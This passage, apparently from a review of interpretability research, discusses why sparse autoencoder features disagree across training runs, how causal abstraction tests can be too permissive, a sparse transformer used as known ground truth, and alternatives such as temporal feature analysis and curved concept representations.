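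SAEs with larger dictionaries agreed less across training runs, and longer training increased agreement. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than those that keep only the k largest activations. The uniqueness theorems for sparse coding guarantee agreement only if the data meet their conditions and training finds a good enough solution. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to training, because the loss has many local optima.

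Too little data can also cause disagreement. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features closely matched those of the 500-million-token SAE after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Both SAEs already reconstructed nearly as well as the 500-million-token one, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features would recur. More data probably won't remove all the disagreement, since Paulo and Belrose used far more and still found 42%.

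Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the disagreement matters less than it seems. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features reappeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group in almost none.

The unstable features were less important. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The researchers chose this ratio because unstable features are active less often. Descriptions of the unstable features also mentioned fragments of words more than three times as often as descriptions of the stable ones.

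The unstable features of different runs lay in largely the same part of the activation space, even though individual features differed. We would expect this if activations spread evenly over a plane, like the round cloud of points described earlier. Each run would find the same plane, which is in the model, but the axes would come from the method and differ between runs. However, the shared part is fairly large, with an effective number of dimensions about 60% of that of the whole space.

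Another way to repeat the experiment is to change the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues took features from an SAE with 1,536 features and added them one at a time to an SAE with 768. The larger SAE had 657 features unlike any in the smaller one, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding these tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. Adding features similar to existing ones tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then encoded the same information twice.

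They also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a large one, to see whether those features had simpler parts. The feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, Germany and a few other things, including words that start with a capital E. This suggests that large dictionaries combine simpler features, as in the "red square" example. But the second SAE was also trained for sparsity, and it left 45% of the variance in the directions unexplained, so its parts aren't necessarily the model's own either.

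### Several circuits for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list and test every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Many different parts of this network computed XOR perfectly on their own. Even within one such circuit, the neurons could be read as logic gates in several consistent ways. This is possible because XOR can be computed as "either input but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers tested two candidate algorithms, and each got a perfect score on a strict causal test at several places in the network.

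Such coincidences are unusually likely with XOR because it has only four possible inputs, so a yes-or-no variable inside the network can follow only 16 patterns. A language model has far more inputs, which rule out more explanations, but it also has far more parts to choose from. Pruning still found a circuit for a nonsense task in a small language model.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept several explanations, as long as each one predicts the model's behavior or helps to control it. They add that researchers who want a single explanation need stricter criteria, or several criteria at once.

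### How much freedom should the map have?

The causal test in that study swaps values between runs. For example, an algorithm might add three numbers by first computing s = a + b and then adding c. If it runs on (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), and the s from the second run replaces the s in the first, the first run's output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. If some part of a network's activations represents s, moving that part from the second run to the first should also give 12. The score is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

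To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the map can be any invertible nonlinear function, almost any network passes this test for almost any algorithm that gives the same outputs. Their main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that each layer's activations can lead to every possible output.

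The proof relies on different inputs producing different activations, which lets the map identify the input and assign whatever value s should have, like a lookup table. After a swap, the map only needs to supply activations that lead to the right output, and the second condition ensures that these exist. The map therefore computes s, so the network doesn't have to. Sutter and colleagues got perfect scores from language models with random weights on a task that those models could not do.

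One reply is that a successful match is evidence about the network because the map is limited. A rotation can't store a separate answer for every input, so if one passes the test on many inputs, the network probably stores s along particular directions. But limiting the map to rotations assumes that networks store information linearly. If a network stores s nonlinearly, a linear map will miss it, and no one has a principled rule for how complex the map may be.

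If a class of maps succeeds on a random network, it is too flexible to tell us anything about a trained one. Testing a map on inputs that weren't used to build it also rules out a pure lookup table, which would fail on them. A method that produces sparse descriptions can likewise be flexible enough to do the network's computation itself. An SAE has little capacity to do this because it computes its features in one linear step followed by a simple nonlinearity, while the eight-layer selector in adversarial parameter decomposition has much more.

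### A model whose parts are known

Nobody knows what the right parts of an ordinary language model are, so nobody can check whether a method has found them. *Sparse Transformer* avoids this problem by using a small model that is sparse by design. The model has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons and keeps only the eight largest activations for each token.

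The neurons are easy to describe. Automatic descriptions predicted whether a neuron was active with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. The researchers therefore treat these neurons as the correct answer when testing whether other methods can find them.

The output of such a layer is a sum of eight known vectors, one for each active neuron, which exactly matches the assumption behind an SAE. The researchers trained an SAE on the outputs of one layer, and a transcoder to predict those outputs from the layer's inputs. Both had the correct total number of features and the correct number of active features. For each neuron's vector, they then looked for the most similar direction each method had learned.

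| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity to the true vectors | 0.709 | 0.465 |
| Reconstruction error | 1.0% | 3.8% |

The transcoder's similarity was 52.6% higher. For comparison, 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would score about 0.24.

The SAE's failure is the more informative result because the true vectors were a possible solution and the reconstruction error was low, yet the SAE learned mostly different directions. Even when a layer really is sparse, a description of its outputs can be accurate and equally sparse but use the wrong directions.

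The transcoder had an advantage because, like the layer it imitated, it is a wide layer with few active units. It stayed well ahead when the researchers changed the number of active features or the rule for selecting them, but it was still very similar to the original layer after these changes. Its average of 0.709 also means that it recovered many of the neurons only partly or not at all.

To get closer to an ordinary model, the researchers trained a dense layer to imitate the sparse one. The dense layer had 1,024 neurons, an eighth as many, with no limit on how many could be active, and its error was 7.8%. When a given sparse neuron was active, about 20 dense neurons typically accounted for 80% of the dense layer's average activity. Each dense neuron was associated mainly with about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron, for example, combined sparse neurons related to body parts, to verbs after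 "they" and to expressions of time.

The weights of a dense neuron also resembled a weighted average of the weights of its sparse neurons. The cosine similarity was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairing. This resemblance is expected under superposition, and here the features came from training on text instead of being invented by the experimenters.

Sparse neurons that were often active together also seemed to share more dense neurons, but this result is harder to interpret. Sharing was measured by averaging the dense activity over the tokens on which each sparse neuron was active. If two sparse neurons are usually active on the same tokens, their averages will be similar however the dense layer works.

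It is doubtful whether this model can stand in for one that was not built to be sparse. The sparse layer was trained with at most eight neurons active, and the dense layer was trained only to copy it. The experiment shows that a dense layer can hold a compressed sparse computation, but not that a dense layer trained directly on text would learn one. The researchers acknowledge that such a small model learns mostly surface patterns and simple features of stories.

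The model is more useful for ruling methods out. If a method can't find the parts of a network that meets its assumptions, there is little reason to trust it on one that may not meet them. A harder test would be to run SAEs and transcoders on the dense copy and count how many of the original sparse neurons they recover.

### Is sparsity the wrong assumption?

These controls test whether a method finds the right sparse features, but some of what a model represents may not consist of sparse features. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out that SAEs treat every token separately. Training them this way amounts to assuming that the features at one token are independent of those at the previous token, and that about as many features are active at the end of a text as at the beginning.

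A story can stay on one subject for many sentences, and a reader has more to keep in mind as it goes on. In the models that Lubana and colleagues studied, activations varied in more dimensions later in a text. A combination of the previous 500 tokens' activations explained up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activations.

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a predictable part, which is a weighted mixture of information from earlier tokens, and a remainder, which represents new information. Only the remainder has to be sparse. On web text, this method and the best SAE had the same reconstruction error, 13.9%, so we can't use the error to judge which assumption is better.

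However, the two methods described the text differently. In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb, although most readers first read "old man" as a phrase. Grouping the words by SAE features gave this misreading, while grouping them by the predictable part gave the correct reading. In stories, the predictable part was similar for tokens from the same event, while SAE features mostly grouped tokens by the word itself.

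The story result has the same weakness as many SAE results. A mixture of earlier activations changes slowly by construction, so it should be similar for neighboring tokens in almost any network, perhaps even a random one. The result for "The old man the boat" is better evidence, because slow change alone wouldn't favor the correct reading. Lubana and colleagues also acknowledge that their method still assumes that, in language, the new information at each token is independent of the new information at the others.

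Another objection is that SAE features are straight lines, while some concepts have curved representations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges days of the week, temperatures, ages and colors along curves or curved surfaces. When the researchers gradually moved activations from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's outputs changed smoothly, which suggests the model uses these shapes.

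Suppose a model places the twelve months evenly around a circle of radius 1. An SAE could give each month its own feature, so only one is active at a time. It could also use four features that point up, down, left and right, with one or two active at a time. The four features describe the circle more simply, but a sparsity penalty favors the twelve, just as it favors "red square" over separate features for color and shape.

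Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data made from known shapes. When about four features could be active, a small group of features covered each shape. With fewer, the shapes broke up into separate pieces, and with more, many redundant features overlapped. The features therefore depended on the limit the researchers chose as well as on the data. SAEs on Llama gave overlapping pieces, such as a feature for cold weather that covered one end of the temperature curve and a feature for extreme heat that covered the other.

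Curved representations could also explain why different runs disagree. The curve for temperature has no natural boundaries, so each run can divide it in different places and do equally well. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features lie in a shared region.

These results are evidence against treating every feature as a single direction, but not against sparsity in general. Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points on a few shapes out of many, so their model is still sparse, but in shapes instead of directions. In their artificial data, they also recovered the shapes from SAE features by grouping features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other.

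The same approach found several curved structures in Llama. Many of the researchers are based at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Its summary of the work, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, concludes that SAEs remain useful as long as people know their limits. Goodfire is also developing methods that look for curved structures directly.

Looking for groups of features gives researchers more freedom than looking for single directions. A group of ten features can span ten dimensions, and a search through thousands of groups may find some attractive curves by chance. Steering the model along a curve is a good test of whether the model uses it. Running the same search on a random network would show how often such curves appear without learning.
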